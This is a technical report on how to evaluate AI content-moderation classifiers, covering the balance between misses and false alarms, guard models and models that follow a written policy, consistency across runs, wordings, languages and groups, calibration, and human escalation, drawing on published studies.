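A newer model isn't necessarily better at both catching harmful items and avoiding false alarms. gpt-5.4-mini misses fewer harmful items than gpt-4.1-mini but raises more false alarms, and its accuracy is only 0.9 points higher. Training a model to reason before it answers can shift the balance between these two errors much further. A version of Llama-3.1-8B with such training flagged 16.5% of harmless items instead of 85%, but it missed 21% of harmful ones instead of 8%.

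Error rates also vary widely between kinds of content, which the averages don't show. Qwen2.5-32B, the most accurate model in the table, wrongly flagged 28% of the harmless requests in XSTest but only 6% of the harmless dialogue in ToxiChat. OLMo missed 94% of the harmful items in one benchmark and 16% in another. Each figure is based on about 100 items, so the margin of error can approach ten points, but the differences are far larger.

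Hu checked how many items are needed to rank the models. With 100 items from each benchmark instead of 200, the five small general-purpose models ranked in the same order every time. That is encouraging for a team with few labels, although these models are very different from each other. Distinguishing two good models that differ by a couple of points would require a much larger test.

### How much a miss costs

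Choosing among these models depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Hu combines the two in a formula. If *p* is the prevalence, *f* the false-alarm rate, *m* the miss rate and λ the number of false alarms that do as much damage as one miss, then

cost per item = (1 − *p*)*f* + λ*pm*.

When missing a harmful item counts the same as flagging a harmless one, and at most 5% of content is harmful, OLMo-2-7B makes the fewest errors of Hu's six open general-purpose models, even though it misses more than half of the harmful items. As with accuracy, a program that flagged nothing would do better on this measure.

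The best choice of model changes when a missed harmful item is given more weight. The next table applies the formula to 1,000 items, ten of them harmful, and expresses the combined weight of all errors as an equivalent number of false alarms.

| | False alarms | Misses | Cost if a miss counts 10 times | Cost if a miss counts 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
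| gpt-4.1-mini | 56 | 2.5 | 81 | 305 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 96 | 1.9 | 115 | 290 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 184 | 0.9 | 193 | 271 |

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, gpt-4.1-mini is the best of the three models, though it barely beats having no classifier at all. If a miss is 100 times as bad, Qwen2.5-32B is the best. A snack company that would just prefer to avoid alcohol content might choose the lower ratio, while a platform looking for threats of violence would choose a much higher one. The team should agree on the ratio before it sees the test results, or it may pick one that favours a model it already likes.

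The error rates in this table come from seven research benchmarks, so they can't predict the cost on any real site. The formula also works with error rates from a team's own test set.

### Guard models against general-purpose models

Hu also ran four guard models on six of the benchmarks. The seventh, on everyday morality, falls outside what guard models are for.

| | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
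|---|---|---|
| Average of six general-purpose models | 32.9% | 18.2% |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% |

All four guards had lower false-alarm rates than the average for the general-purpose models. Llama-3.1-8B raises that average a lot, but without it the average is still about 23%, higher than any guard's rate. On average, the guards' confidence also matched their accuracy better than the general-purpose models' did.

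The misses are less consistent. ShieldGemma misses half of the harmful items, many of them in categories its developers never meant it to cover. Its policy lists four types of harm, while one of the benchmarks, BeaverTails, has 14. Missing items outside those four types doesn't really violate ShieldGemma's policy, but it would be a problem for a platform that had assumed the model covered everything harmful. Comparing a model's categories with the platform's own policy takes an hour and would rule out some models before any testing.

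WildGuard looks like the best of the four, but its training data overlaps with the benchmark of the same name, and the same is true of Aegis, so their scores may partly reflect familiarity with the test. The overlap is greater in *GuardEval* (Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues, 2026), which merged existing datasets into a benchmark with 106 categories, trained a version of Google's Gemma 3 on it, and compared that model with others. The trained model reached an F1 of 0.83 at judging users' requests, against 0.64 for OpenAI's moderation model and 0.61 for Llama Guard 3. Some of that lead is probably real, since training on relevant examples does help. But the model had also learned the benchmark's categories and its labellers' habits, which the other models hadn't, so an advertiser with a different policy can't count on the same advantage.

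The earlier Bluesky results are more relevant to a team with its own written policy. Even with Bluesky's policy in its prompt, Llama Guard 4 did worse than the general-purpose Llama 4. A guard model makes more sense when its built-in categories already match the team's policy and false alarms are the main worry.

### Newer models and long policies

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, June 2026) is the newest large test of leading models with custom policies. The researchers wrote 3,000 policies, each with about 20 rules, for 1,000 chatbot conversations. They tested ten leading general-purpose models and five guard models that accept written policies. An answer counted as correct only if it listed every rule the conversation broke and no others.

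The policies come in three levels of difficulty. At the lowest level, each rule is independent of the others, but some rules cover the same topic as the conversation without applying to it. The middle level adds exceptions that cancel a rule and conditions that make one stricter. The car maker's exception for recovery stories would belong here. At the highest level, the policy uses invented concepts and terms, so a model can't rely on what it learned about harm in training.

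GPT-5.5 did best. It gave the exact list of broken rules in 54.0% of cases at the lowest level, 35.3% at the middle level and 12.9% at the highest. This scoring is severe because an error on any one of about 20 rules makes the whole list wrong. If errors on different rules were independent, 54.0% would correspond to judging each rule correctly about 97% of the time, and 12.9% to about 90%. These per-rule figures overstate how well the model detects violations, because most conversations break only some of the rules and a model gets the rest right by leaving them off the list.

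An advertiser rarely needs the exact list of rules an article breaks. If the article breaks three and the model finds two, the advertiser still keeps its ad off the page. The drop between the first two levels should still concern anyone whose policy depends on exceptions, because missing an exception can reverse the verdict. The drop at the top level probably matters less for ordinary policies, which seldom use invented terms. Zhang, He and colleagues also found that models did better when the policy in the prompt was more clearly structured, which a team can try without changing its model.

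Language models helped write the benchmark's conversations and policies, which other models checked and people reviewed in two rounds. The benchmark tests conversations with chatbots, and news articles or videos may be easier or harder to judge. The 54% result is from mid-2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since June, so today's best model may do considerably better.

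### Small models that read a policy

A general-purpose model can take seconds to judge a message, which is too slow for live chat. Decision models, a new group, avoid this delay by generating no text. They read the policy and the content once and return a score for each of a fixed set of answers, such as yes and no. TypeSafe AI released one called Jev in September 2026, and OpenAI and Amazon soon followed, according to the Ukrainian report *Нові моделі прийняття рішень ШІ можуть змінити модерацію контенту* (Сизов, 2026).

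Musubi, a moderation company, released PolicyLM-1.7B in October. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) describes how the model takes a policy in plain English and scores a message for several categories at once. It has 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind chatbots. Musubi aims for a verdict in under 50 milliseconds, and a platform can change the policy without retraining the model. The announcement gives no error rates, and Ponak and colleagues published their guide jointly with Musubi.

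Musubi disclosed more about the weaknesses of an earlier version with one billion parameters. *PolicyLM-1B*, a page by Baseten, which hosts the model, sums up the advice as "Triage, not authority" and tells users to send flags to a person or a stronger model before banning anyone. The model's verdict depends mostly on the content and not closely on each clause of the policy, so changing one rule may not change the verdict. This is a serious limitation for a model marketed as following a written policy. If the car maker added its exception for recovery stories, the older PolicyLM might still flag them.

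It can also process only about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) at a time, including both the policy and the content. Bluesky's 3,000-word policy alone would not fit. The larger successor may have fixed some of these problems. A buyer can check by running the same pages with and without one exception and counting how many verdicts change.

Zentropi, which Dave Willner co-founded, has been building models of this kind for longer. *CoPE* (2025) reports that the company's first CoPE model had nine billion parameters and took less than 200 milliseconds per item on a data-centre chip. A new version, CoPE-B-S1, came out in October 2026 and handles questions about several policies in one pass.

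Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) explains that when an ordinary model is asked several questions at once, its answer to one can influence its answer to the next. Running each question separately avoids this but multiplies the cost. Zentropi trained the new model to keep its answers independent, but still suggests rerunning questions with uncertain answers separately before any serious action. The car maker's five questions would be a good test of that independence. If the answers change when the model gets the questions one at a time, they are still influencing each other.

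Zentropi also publishes a score for "steerability", meaning how faithfully a model follows the policy it is given. The table shows the scores and prices from Zentropi's *Our Birthday Present to the Trust & Safety Community* (4 November 2026). The last column assumes 2,500 tokens per page for the policy and the article together.

| | Steerability | Price per million tokens | Cost of 100,000 pages |
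|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.777 | $2.50 | $625 |
| CoPE-B-S1 | 0.766 | $0.01 | $2.50 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.724 | $0.03 | $7.50 |
| Jev 1.14 | 0.622 | $0.042 | $10.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.516 | $5.00 | $1,250 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.045 | $0.18 | $45 |

On these figures, CoPE-B-S1 almost matches GPT-5.4 at 1/250 of the price. But Zentropi designed the benchmark, trained CoPE-B-S1 for this kind of task and sells the model. The low score for Claude Opus 4.6 is odd, because it almost always agreed with GPT-5.4 Mini when Berlin and Swanda gave it a 300-line harassment policy. Both results can be right, since steerability and agreement between models are different measurements, but a team should test the models on its own policy before it drops Opus or adopts CoPE based on this table. Llama Guard 4's score near zero is easier to believe, given its results with Bluesky's policy.

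Other companies sell similar models. Mistral's Shieldstral handles images and text and covers 12 languages, according to FriendliAI, which hosts it. Shieldstral is the model that flagged a third of the random Bluesky posts. Hugging Face's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview* describes an NVIDIA model with four billion parameters that can skip its written reasoning to save time.

Small models may also inherit biases from the larger models they are built from. Leybovich (2026), in *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias*, compared requests about China with similar requests about other places. On a 100-point scale of how much a request deserved restriction, Perplexity's decision model scored the requests about China 16 points higher. The difference was 5.1 points for Google's Gemini Decision 1 and −0.2 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions. Leybovich attributes the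 bias to Qwen, the Chinese model family underlying Perplexity's model and many others. Leybovich works for Hirundo, which makes a patch for the problem. The test covered requests to AI systems, so it doesn't show that such a model would rate news about China as unsuitable for ads, but a publisher with a lot of China coverage has good reason to check.

At these prices, running the model may be the smallest part of the total cost. Suppose a team replaces GPT-5.4 with CoPE-B-S1 and saves about $620 on 100,000 pages. If reviewers earn $20 an hour and spend 30 seconds on each flagged page, $620 pays for about 3,700 checks. At 1% prevalence, the cheaper model would cancel the saving if it wrongly flagged four more of every 100 safe pages than GPT-5.4 does.

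## Testing consistency across runs, wordings, languages and groups

A recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% describe one run of one model with one wording of the policy. These figures may change when someone edits the prompt or the developer updates the model, and they may already be wrong for posts in Tamil. A team can check by changing one thing at a time, rerunning the same test items and counting how many verdicts differ.

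The total number of flags is a poor measure of consistency because it can stay the same while individual verdicts change. Suppose an edit to the prompt makes the example classifier pass 1,000 of the 5,850 pages it used to flag, and flag 1,000 that it used to pass. It still flags 5,850 pages, and its miss and false-alarm rates could also be unchanged. Only 2% of all verdicts have flipped, but 17% of the flagged pages have been replaced. A team should therefore count flips in each direction, give them as a share of flagged pages as well as of all pages, and report the change in both error rates.

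### Repeating the same input

The first test is to send the model the same items several times without changing anything. Most models have a temperature setting, which controls how random the choice of each word is. Identical inputs sometimes produce different verdicts even at temperature 0, where the model should always choose the most likely word.

In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro judged which of two chatbot answers was better for each of 50 prompts, repeating the test ten times at temperature 0. It gave the same verdict in all ten runs for 40 of the prompts. On the other ten, any two runs disagreed about a third of the time, roughly as often as they would if the verdicts split 8–2. The overall winner was the same in every run. Choosing between two decent answers probably involves more close calls than recognising a wine review, so a moderation classifier may well change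 its verdict less often, except on borderline pages.

Average error rates can vary very little between runs. *BELLS-O* (2026) ran moderation systems five times each, and OpenAI's moderation service caught 74.1% of harmful prompts, varying by only about 0.1 percentage points between runs. The uncertainty from having just 1,100 harmful prompts was much larger, with an interval from 71.4% to 76.6%. Hu repeated tests with three random seeds, the numbers that start a computer's random choices. Across 25 combinations of model and benchmark, the standard deviation of either error rate was at most 1.2 percentage points. This is not surprising, because Hu had the models always pick the most likely answer, so changing the seed could have almost no effect.

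Two runs are too few to find the unstable pages. If a model flags a page 80% of the time, two runs will agree on it 68% of the time, while ten runs will include at least one disagreement 89% of the time. The flip rate between identical runs is also the noise floor for every later test. If 2% of verdicts flip between identical runs, a 2% flip rate after a prompt edit is not evidence that the edit had an effect. The result is bad if the flips fall mostly on flagged pages, or on pages that human reviewers found clear.

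Identical answers on every run show that a classifier is repeatable, but those answers can still be wrong. Llama-3.1-8B flagged every harmless item in the everyday-morality benchmark that Hu used. A model that overlooks the car maker's exception for recovery stories will avoid the same recovery story on each of ten runs, and a majority vote won't correct the error. Hu also tried using agreement among five sampled answers to find likely errors, but for all six models this worked less well than using the probability the model assigned to its verdict.

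### Rewording the policy and swapping the answers

The next test is to reword the policy without changing its meaning and see whether the model's labels change. Someone who knows the policy should check the new version first, because label changes caused by an accidental change in meaning would look like instability.

Hu tried this with four small open models on three benchmarks, which makes 12 combinations. In the original prompt, the model answered A to flag an item and B to pass it. One variant reworded the instruction, and another kept the wording but swapped the two letters. These are the false-alarm and miss rates on one of the benchmarks, a set of requests to chatbots:

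| | Original prompt | Reworded | Letters swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% / 21% | 45% / 24% | 36% / 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12% / 27% | 13% / 30% | 6% / 33% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 25% / 12% | 30% / 7% | 6% / 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 5% / 33% | 17% / 24% | 31% / 9% |

Hu summarises the results by direction of error, meaning whether a model's false-alarm rate is higher or lower than its miss rate. Rewording the instruction left the direction unchanged in 11 of the 12 combinations. Swapping the answer letters A and B reversed it in four, all with Gemma or OLMo. Gemma seems to lean towards answering A, so it flagged much less when B meant flagging. OLMo leans towards B, so it flagged more.

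The direction of a model's errors can stay the same even when its error rates change a lot. On XSTest, the benchmark of harmless requests that sound dangerous, Llama's false-alarm rate fell from 97% to 49% when Hu reworded the instruction and to 33% when Hu swapped the letters. Both results count as "no change" because Llama still raised more false alarms than it missed harmful items. Llama's tendency to flag nearly everything, which made it look unusable in Hu's main comparison, therefore comes partly from the prompt. With the letters swapped, its false alarms dropped sharply on all three benchmarks, and its miss rate never went above 17%. It still isn't a good moderator, but a team that used a different prompt could easily rank these models in a different order.

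All four models have nine billion parameters or fewer, and larger ones may be more consistent. In the Bluesky study, Majumdar and colleagues found that Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 classified 95 to 96% of random posts the same way however detailed the policy was. But most random posts are plainly harmless under any version of the policy, which makes such high agreement easier to reach.

Whether a result is bad depends on volume. If a paraphrase moves the false-alarm rate from 5% to 7%, it adds nearly 2,000 wrongful flags per 100,000 pages in the running example, and few teams would accept that from a change of wording. Reading the pages whose labels changed usually helps. If most of them depend on the same clause, that clause is probably ambiguous and needs a definition. A team can ask the model to answer with words such as "avoid" and "allow" instead of letters, but it should still test both orders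 of the options in the prompt. With graded labels, it can list the risk levels from high to low and then from low to high.

### Changing the model version

A new version of a model can have the same average error rates as the old one and still make different mistakes. The team should therefore run both versions on the same items and compare their decisions item by item.

Suppose the old version catches 125 of 139 unsafe pages and the new one catches 115. Recall has dropped from 90% to 83%. If the versions had judged separate samples of this size, a gap of seven points could easily be chance. But they judged the same pages, so the team can look only at those where the verdict changed. Say the new version catches 3 pages that the old one missed, and misses 13 that the old one caught. If the versions were equally good, each of those 16 changes would be as likely to go one way as the other. Sixteen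 coin tosses give a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time, so the drop is probably real. (Statisticians call this McNemar's test.)

Not every update causes trouble. *BELLS-O* compared two runs of OpenAI's moderation service about six months apart and found that the detection rate had risen by 0.1 points on users' prompts and fallen by 1 point on chatbots' replies. A team should still save each verdict as it goes, because a model may become unavailable. xAI had withdrawn Grok 4.1 Fast by the time of the project's repeated runs, so nobody could run it again.

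Customers of a commercial moderation service may not know that its model has changed. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five such services, and three disclosed no date for their model. The researchers ran most of their tests in spring 2024, repeated them that summer and got consistent results. If a service doesn't announce updates, customers can detect them only by rerunning a fixed set of items.

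### When good models disagree

Switching to another company's model can change scores considerably. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) built more than 1.3 million sentences from templates, so that the same abusive phrases appeared with each of 125 groups. Seven systems, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, scored the sentences for hate speech from 0 to 1. For 98 of the groups, the scores had a standard deviation above 0.2 across the systems. Hateful sentences about Christians, for example, averaged 0.97 on Mistral's service and 0.59 on Google's Perspective.

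Part of that gap is only a difference in scale. Fasching and Lelkes worked out that Mistral's service flags text scoring above about 0.63, while OpenAI's cut-off is about 0.40, so a score of 0.5 would be flagged only by OpenAI's. They also chose not to give the general-purpose models a definition of hate speech, so each applied its own. A shared written policy would probably bring the verdicts closer, as it did for harassment in Berlin and Swanda's tests. A low score for abuse of "woke people" isn't necessarily an error, because many policies protect only groups defined by traits such as race, religion or disability.

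Some of the differences are too large to be explained by different scoring scales. Mistral's service scored positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored them at 0.03. Praise for Klan members violates only some moderation policies, so a team that hasn't written down whether its own policy prohibits such praise will end up applying the default of the model it bought.

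Models can classify the same text differently even when they share a design and training data and are about equally accurate. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained the same toxicity classifier 40 times, changing only the random seed. (These seeds produced different models, whereas Hu's could affect only how a finished model chose its answer.) They kept the 35 versions with similar accuracy and ran them on four public datasets. At least two versions differed on 34% of the texts, including some on which all the human labellers had agreed.

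Gomez and colleagues compare this to a judge who flips a coin in 34% of cases, which overstates the disagreement a bit. With a fair coin, two versions picked at random would disagree on half of the contested texts, or 17% of all texts. The measured figure was 8.3%, which corresponds to a typical split of about 86 to 14. The 34% would also grow if they trained more versions, because one differing verdict is enough to make a text contested. The 8.3% is a better guide to how many verdicts would change if a platform had deployed another version. It may still be too high for ordinary content and current models, because the study used small, older classifiers and deliberately hard datasets.

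Still, whether a post in the 8.3% stays up depends on a random number, and no rule in the policy explains the difference. The person who wrote the post can't discover this, because the verdict looks the same whether or not the other versions would have agreed. Only comparing models reveals the problem. Appealing to the same model will usually produce the same answer, so an appeal should go to a human reviewer, or at least to a different model.

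Gomez and colleagues argue that such removals violate principles of free expression and fair procedure in international human rights law, though they acknowledge that this law mainly binds states, not companies. Human moderators also disagree, so on a platform with thousands of them, a decision can depend on who reviews the post. But their mistakes differ from one moderator to the next, while a single model makes the same mistake on every similar post. Someone whose way of writing the model misclassifies could therefore lose post after post.

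A team can measure how much two models disagree by running its two best candidates on the same pages. If each flags about 6% of pages but only half of those flags are on the same pages, the choice of model strongly affects which pages are flagged, even if the error rates are similar.

### How an average hides a bad slice

Errors tend to cluster in particular kinds of content, or slices, and an overall rate can hide them. A false-alarm rate of 1% could be 0.5% on 95% of safe content and 10.5% on the rest:

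0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 10.5% = 1%.

If a classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of the 95,000 safe posts in one group and 10.5% of the 5,000 in another, it makes 475 wrongful flags in the first group and 525 in the second. If the smaller group consists of posts in a minority language, a safe post in that language is 21 times as likely to be flagged as one in the larger group.

An ordinary random sample contains too few posts from the small slice to measure its false-alarm rate well. Of 1,000 random safe posts, about 50 would come from that slice, and about five of those would be false alarms. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 10.5% to within three percentage points takes about 400 safe posts from the slice alone. The team therefore needs a stratified sample, with each important slice as a stratum. If it checks 20 slices at the usual 95% confidence level, about one will look unusual by chance, so it should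 confirm a bad result on new items before rewriting the policy.

The source of the test items can matter as much as their subject. The guard model WildGuard reached an F1 of 0.89 at judging users' requests on its developers' own test set, but Machlovi and colleagues measured only 0.28 on their GuardEval benchmark. The second score is suspiciously low. It averages the F1 for safe and unsafe items, and a program that always gave the more common answer would score at least 0.33. Mismatched definitions of "unsafe" may explain part of the drop, so it is worth reading some of the errors before attributing the drop to the model.

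Content that people have reworded to get past filters should be a slice of its own, with regular additions of new examples.

### Languages and dialects

A good score in English is weak evidence of how well a model works in other languages. Machlovi and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation service and Llama Guard 3 were nearly equal on HateCheck, an English test of hate speech detection, with F1 scores of 0.80 and 0.82. On a multilingual toxicity test, OpenAI's service scored 0.78 and Llama Guard 3 scored 0.34. The multilingual scores are averages over languages, so a platform with many users in Indonesia, for example, would still need to test Indonesian.

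Testing the same content in several forms can isolate the effect of language. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) compared clean text with a Tamil version and a code-mixed one, which combines languages within a post as many bilingual people do. The moderation decision often changed, more often for Tamil than for the code-mixed text. In the code-mixed form, harmless posts that the system had allowed tended to be flagged or sent to the review queue. Hateful posts were less likely to be missed, so a team that measured only recall would have seen an improvement and overlooked the effect on harmless posts.

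A fluent speaker needs to check the translations, since a mild phrase can become an insult in another language. Translated items also lack the slang and local references of native posts, so a proper test set includes posts created in the language, such as the Japanese video on caffeine addiction that all of Zefr's models misclassified as drug content.

Dialects within one language also need testing. Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025) found in *Who Speaks Matters* that signs of a speaker's linguistic identity could change whether a model classified a text as hateful. How often this happened differed between ethnicities, and larger models were more robust. A team can write the same harmless messages in a standard form and in a dialect its users speak, then compare how often the model wrongly flags each version.

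### Speech about groups

Hate speech classifiers can over-flag and under-flag speech about the same group, depending on its wording. Hartmann and colleagues sent about five million queries to the five commercial services. The table shows false-alarm and miss rates on two of their four datasets. One is made up of short posts with openly hateful language, and the other is mostly posts that imply a stereotype.

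| | Open hate: false alarms / misses | Implied hate: false alarms / misses |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 44% / 20% | 13% / 25% |
| Google | 77% / 4% | 50% / 22% |
| Microsoft | 61% / 10% | 32% / 42% |
| OpenAI | 41% / 9% | 9% / 53% |
| Perspective | 42% / 21% | 22% / 55% |

Every service raised more false alarms on the first dataset and missed more hate in the second, probably because the services rely heavily on individual words. The researchers estimated how much each word contributed to wrong verdicts. They found that words like "gay" and "jews" made the services more likely to flag harmless sentences, while positive words like "lucky" and "health" made them more likely to miss hateful ones.

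Results for individual groups could be far worse than the average. On a third dataset, Google's service had an overall false-alarm rate of 39%. That dataset included 400 statements about Jewish people, half hateful and half harmless. The service flagged 385 of them, so it must have wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

Comparing error rates between groups isn't entirely fair, because statements about one group may be harder to judge. To avoid this problem, Hartmann and colleagues changed only the name of the group in a sentence and compared the scores before and after. They used 34 pairs of neutral terms, since swapping in a slur would change the meaning. Terms for LGBTQ people raised the scores for every service, but the effect varied between terms. "Gay" raised the score by 0.24 on average, compared with 0.05 for the broader label. Terms for Latino people mostly scored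 slightly lower than "white".

These services may have improved since 2024. Some of the apparent false alarms were also correct flags, but too few to explain the pattern. When the researchers read a sample of 928, they judged that between 2% and 13% of them, depending on the service, were hateful.

The same swap is easy to use on classifiers that screen articles for advertising. A team can take a harmless wedding article, change the couple from a man and a woman to two men, and check that the verdict stays the same. If the verdict changes on more than the occasional article, the classifier is reacting to the group, and publishers will lose advertising for writing about that group.

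Better training data can reduce the problem. Sony PlayStation's classifiers were trained on past moderation cases, in which some groups appeared mostly as targets of abuse, so the classifiers also flagged positive messages about those groups. According to Bernard, the company used language models to write a more balanced set of training examples, which reduced false alarms without a matching rise in misses. A team that uses a general-purpose model usually can't retrain it, but can state in the policy that naming a group is not a sign of hate and then rerun the swap test.

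### Satire, news, images and video

GuardEval has no separate results for satire or news, so a team that cares about them has to collect its own items, and pairs work well here too. A sincere article that blames migrants for an epidemic may share most of its vocabulary with a satirical one that mocks the idea, as may an extremist's speech with a news report that quotes it. If the policy treats the two items in a pair differently, the classifier should score a point only when it gets both right. Scoring them separately would give credit to a model that flags everything or passes everything, because it would get one item in each pair right.

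Results on images need to be separated by category and source. Machlovi and colleagues reproduce scores from an earlier benchmark for GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images. Its overall score was 0.71 out of 1 for both real-world and AI-generated images. But it scored 0.56 on real hateful images and 0.25 on generated ones, and 0.61 on real political images and 0.91 on generated ones. A newer model will have different weak spots, and its overall score is just as unlikely to show them.

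A team that tests a video classifier with and without images should also count how many verdicts change. If adding the images almost never changes a verdict, the classifier may be relying mainly on the words, and it could approve silent battle footage that has a bland title. A few dozen silent clips would be enough to check this.

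## Setting thresholds, sending cases to people and monitoring after launch

A classifier in daily use can flag a page, pass it or escalate it to a human reviewer. Escalation costs money, so a team wants to use it where the model's verdict is most likely to be wrong. To find those cases, the team needs a measure of the model's confidence and a way to check whether that measure is reliable.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

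Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the prompt tells the model to answer A to flag a page or B to pass it, the operator can read the probabilities of those two letters. Suppose A has 0.72 and B has 0.08, with the rest spread over tokens that aren't valid answers. The model's confidence in A is then A's share of the two combined, 0.72/0.80, or 90%.

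Operators can also ask the model to state its confidence, say from 1 to 10, or ask the same question several times with randomness switched on. If four of five answers are "flag", the confidence is 80%. Both methods work when a company hides the token probabilities, as OpenAI does for gpt-5.4-mini. Asking five times costs about five times as much.

Hu tried all three methods on the six general-purpose models in the Safety-Flag benchmark. For every model, the stated scores matched real accuracy better than the token probabilities did. But the token probabilities were better at separating wrong verdicts from right ones, perhaps because the stated scores use a ten-point scale, which gives many items the same score. Token probabilities are therefore the better choice for deciding which pages to review first, if a team can get them.

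### Calibration error and temperature scaling

Expected calibration error measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. The team sorts labelled verdicts into bins by confidence and finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct verdicts. It then averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more verdicts. With 1,000 verdicts, the calculation might look like this:

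| Confidence | Verdicts | Average confidence | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | 700 | 98% | 88% | 10 points |
| 70–90% | 200 | 80% | 74% | 6 points |
| 50–70% | 100 | 60% | 57% | 3 points |

The expected calibration error is 0.7 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.1 × 3 = 8.5 points, or 0.085.

All six of Hu's general-purpose models were overconfident, with calibration errors between 0.126 and 0.368. A model with a low calibration error can still moderate poorly. OLMo-2-7B had almost the lowest error, at 0.127, but missed more than half of the harmful items. Llama-3.1-8B confidently flagged nearly everything, which gave it an error of only 0.03 on harmful items but 0.73 on harmless ones, so it is worth calculating the error separately for each group.

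Temperature scaling is a simple correction. It converts a confidence *c* into log-odds, divides them by a constant *T*, and converts the result back:

log-odds *L* = ln(*c* / (1 − *c*))

scaled confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−*L*/*T*)).

A confidence of 98.9% has log-odds of about 4.5. With *T* = 9, these shrink to 0.5, and the scaled confidence is only 62%. (The temperature setting that controls a model's randomness does the same division before the model picks a word. Here the model has already answered, and only its reported confidence changes.)

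Hu chose the *T* that made each model's probabilities fit the correct labels best on half of the items, then measured the calibration error on the other half. These are averages over 20 random splits:

| | Fitted *T* | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 0.125 | 0.038 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 0.169 | 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 0.194 | 0.051 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 0.198 | 0.035 |
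| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 0.125 | 0.048 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 0.368 | 0.118 |

Temperature scaling cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6 without changing any verdicts. It divides the log-odds by a positive number, which keeps their sign, so any item with a violation probability above 50% stays above 50%. It also keeps the items in the same order.

Scaling can change how many verdicts meet a fixed threshold. Suppose an operator acts automatically only when confidence is at least 95%. Llama-3.1-8B would need a raw confidence within a few trillionths of 100% to reach 95% after scaling, so nearly every case would go to a person. That is sensible, because the model was right only 54% of the time.

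A *T* fitted on a benchmark can still give misleading probabilities on a real stream, where unsafe items may be much rarer. About half of Hu's items were harmful. On such a set, a well-calibrated 90% chance that an item is unsafe means odds of 9 to 1. If only 1% of the real stream is unsafe, there are 99 safe pages for every unsafe one, so the odds fall to 9 to 99, or a chance of about 8%. Changing *T* can't correct this, because dividing the log-odds by *T* only moves every probability towards or away from 50%. The team also has to add a constant to the log-odds (here ln(1/99), or about −4.6) and should then check the result on pages from its own stream.

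### Reviewing the least confident verdicts

Escalation requires a model's wrong verdicts to rank near the bottom by confidence, but the confidence scores don't have to be calibrated. Hu tested this ranking by removing each model's least confident verdicts, as if people had reviewed them, and measuring the error rate on the rest.

| | No review | Least confident 20% reviewed | Least confident half reviewed |
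|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 13.7% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 20.9% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% |

When people review the half of the cases that the model is least confident about, they see about three quarters of Gemma-2-9B's errors but 62% of OLMo-2-7B's, not much more than the 50% they would see in a random half. OLMo passes many harmful items with high confidence, so reviewing its doubtful cases misses them.

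Reviewing half of the verdicts is also rarely practical. For the running example's 100,000 pages, that would take one person more than ten working weeks at 30 seconds per page. Reviewing 20% is more realistic, but at that level the choice of model matters more than the review. Qwen2.5-32B with no review makes fewer errors than Mistral-7B makes on the verdicts that remain after people have checked a fifth of them.

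### Learning when to escalate

A team can combine several signs of uncertainty. In *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), Bachar, Levi and colleagues trained a small second model to predict whether a language model's verdict was right. Most of them work for Zefr, the vendor behind the 1,500-video test.

The language model answers each question with one of four numbers: 0 for no, 1 for yes, 2 for too little evidence and 3 for an unclear policy. A second model, a simple regression, estimates the chance that the verdict is correct. It uses the probabilities of those answers, the language model's stated confidence and whether the language model chose 2 or 3. If the estimate falls below a threshold, a person reviews the item.

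Knowing which kind of "unsure" applies also helps decide who should get a case. A video with a missing transcript can go to an experienced reviewer, while a case that the policy doesn't cover can go to whoever writes the policy. Bachar and colleagues also tried having the language models reason step by step before answering, but left this out because it inflated the models' confidence and made that confidence less accurate.

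They tested the method on nine models, using Zefr's videos and a set of English texts from OpenAI. It worked most clearly for GPT-4o-mini on the texts, where 150 of about 900 test verdicts were wrong. The best simple rule, which escalates a verdict when the top two answers have similar probabilities, sent 331 verdicts to people. The trained model sent 148. The published costs imply that the simple rule caught about 103 of the errors and the trained model about 100, so the trained model caught nearly as many while sending people less than half as many verdicts.

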